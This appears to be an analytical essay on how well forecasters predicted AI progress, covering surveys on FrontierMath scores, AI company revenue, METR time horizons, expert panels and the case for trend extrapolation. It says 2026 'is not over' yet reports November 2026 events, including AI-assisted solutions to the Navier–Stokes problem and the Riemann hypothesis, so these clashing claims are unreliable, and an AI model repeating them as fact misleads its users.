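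OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%, which no trend in the earlier scores had suggested. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Epoch AI's analysis describes its author's attempt in May 2025 to forecast AI performance on FrontierMath by decomposition. About a quarter of the benchmark's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. An AI that could solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems might therefore score close to 75%, which the author thought a reasonable forecast. The best AI reached 40.7%. The levels describe how much training a person needs to solve a problem, and they were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

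### Why nearly everyone underestimated revenue

Many forecasters did extrapolate revenue, assuming it would double or triple in a year. But the survey's $4.7 billion included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still more than a third below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

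A decomposition by company would have come closer. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes. If OpenAI's tripled and Anthropic's grew tenfold, the total would be

3 × 5.5 + 10 × 0.9 = 25.5 billion dollars

This calculation benefits from hindsight, but it works for a general reason. When the parts of a total grow at different rates, the fastest part makes up more of the total each year, so the total grows faster than its past trend suggests. Splitting the total helps here because each company has its own revenue record to extend. AI 2027 also did well on this question, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone. The AI Futures Project puts the outcome at about $20 billion.

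Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Several other high-ranking forecasters made the same two errors. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and their largest errors were also overestimates of test scores.

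### What short-term accuracy says about long-term dates

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the 2025 results would "naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, because the median respondent, who forecast that date, was about right on test scores.

The same survey's results are a good reason not to accept this. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the test scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If accurate forecasts of test scores were evidence for human-level AI by 2030, they would be equally strong evidence for the later dates. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when human-level AI will arrive, as Lifland and Erdil do.

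Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. A forecaster's record on short-term questions is therefore weak evidence for their view of AGI, whatever that view is.

### Early results for 2026

The year is not over, but several forecasts for 2026 already look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5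 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Simple extrapolation would have matched the panel or beaten it, depending on the doubling time. About 8.4 months remained when the survey opened:

- Doubling every seven months, METR's original trend: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4 hours
- Doubling every four months, Kokotajlo's estimate that spring: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 6.4 hours

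METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to about 7 hours at 80% if success falls with task length at β = 1. The comparison is rough because METR was using harder tasks by then, but it favours the faster trend.

The panel also seems to have expected growth in the time horizon to slow sharply. Experts gave an 80% time horizon of eight hours an even chance of arriving by 2030. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within eight months, but allowed three or four years for about 1.2 more doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours. Plotting both forecasts on one graph would have shown a forecaster that the slowdown needed an explanation.

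AI progress in mathematics has surprised people even more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and again in November, when AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 60% chance is about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, but even 81% is only about 10% a year. The experts had no trend in solved prize problems to extend, because AI had not yet solved any.

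Traders on prediction markets did not foresee the pace of AI progress either. Early in 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 13% chance that AI would score at least 80% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. By midyear, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance at 98.9%.

Cotra tried to forecast abilities that have no measured trend. In January she picked five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance, which implied about five successes in total. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). By then AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the year's mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple story game good enough to sell. It had also proved results worthy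 of a leading mathematics journal, though it had perhaps not written them up well enough. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party unaided, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was clearly beyond it.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The tasks on her list most like ordinary work are the party and the wedding, which depend on other people who have to answer messages and may change their minds.

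### The case for trend extrapolation

The AI Futures Project has argued that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. The energy forecasts support this claim, and the 2022 tournament supports it less directly. Hans Moravec's failed forecast of AGI by 2010, one of the project's own historical examples, does not support it.

On AI questions, extrapolation's score has depended on which trend the forecaster chose. Doubling times of seven months and four months both come from the same METR data, and tripling was as reasonable a guess as any for total revenue. Choosing a trend takes judgement, so the scores can't cleanly separate extrapolation from intuition.

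The project's revisions in early 2026 combined measurement and personal judgment. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four after seeing new measurements. He also cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of the shift came from his impression of one model.

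Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about all the methods. They think extrapolation has done reasonably well in nearby fields, and their main example is Moore's law. But they report that chip companies came to plan around Moore's law because they feared falling behind it. A trend is easier to predict when an industry treats it as a target.

Their review finds no validation for forecasts of AGI itself. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. It also finds that single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and that outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. titotal's work on AI 2027 and Crox's on Davidson's model are partial exceptions. Both found problems large enough to matter, which suggests more such checks would be worthwhile.

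People also tend to remember the trends that lasted. The best score on MMLU rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, or 14 points a year. Another year at that pace would have taken it to 100%. Instead, leading models levelled off in the high 80s, and forecasters moved to harder tests. METR's time horizon became the standard series partly because it kept rising. A fair test of extrapolation would choose the trends in advance and include those that later flatten or that people stop measuring.

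The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One that comes closer to the milestone forecasters care about is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.
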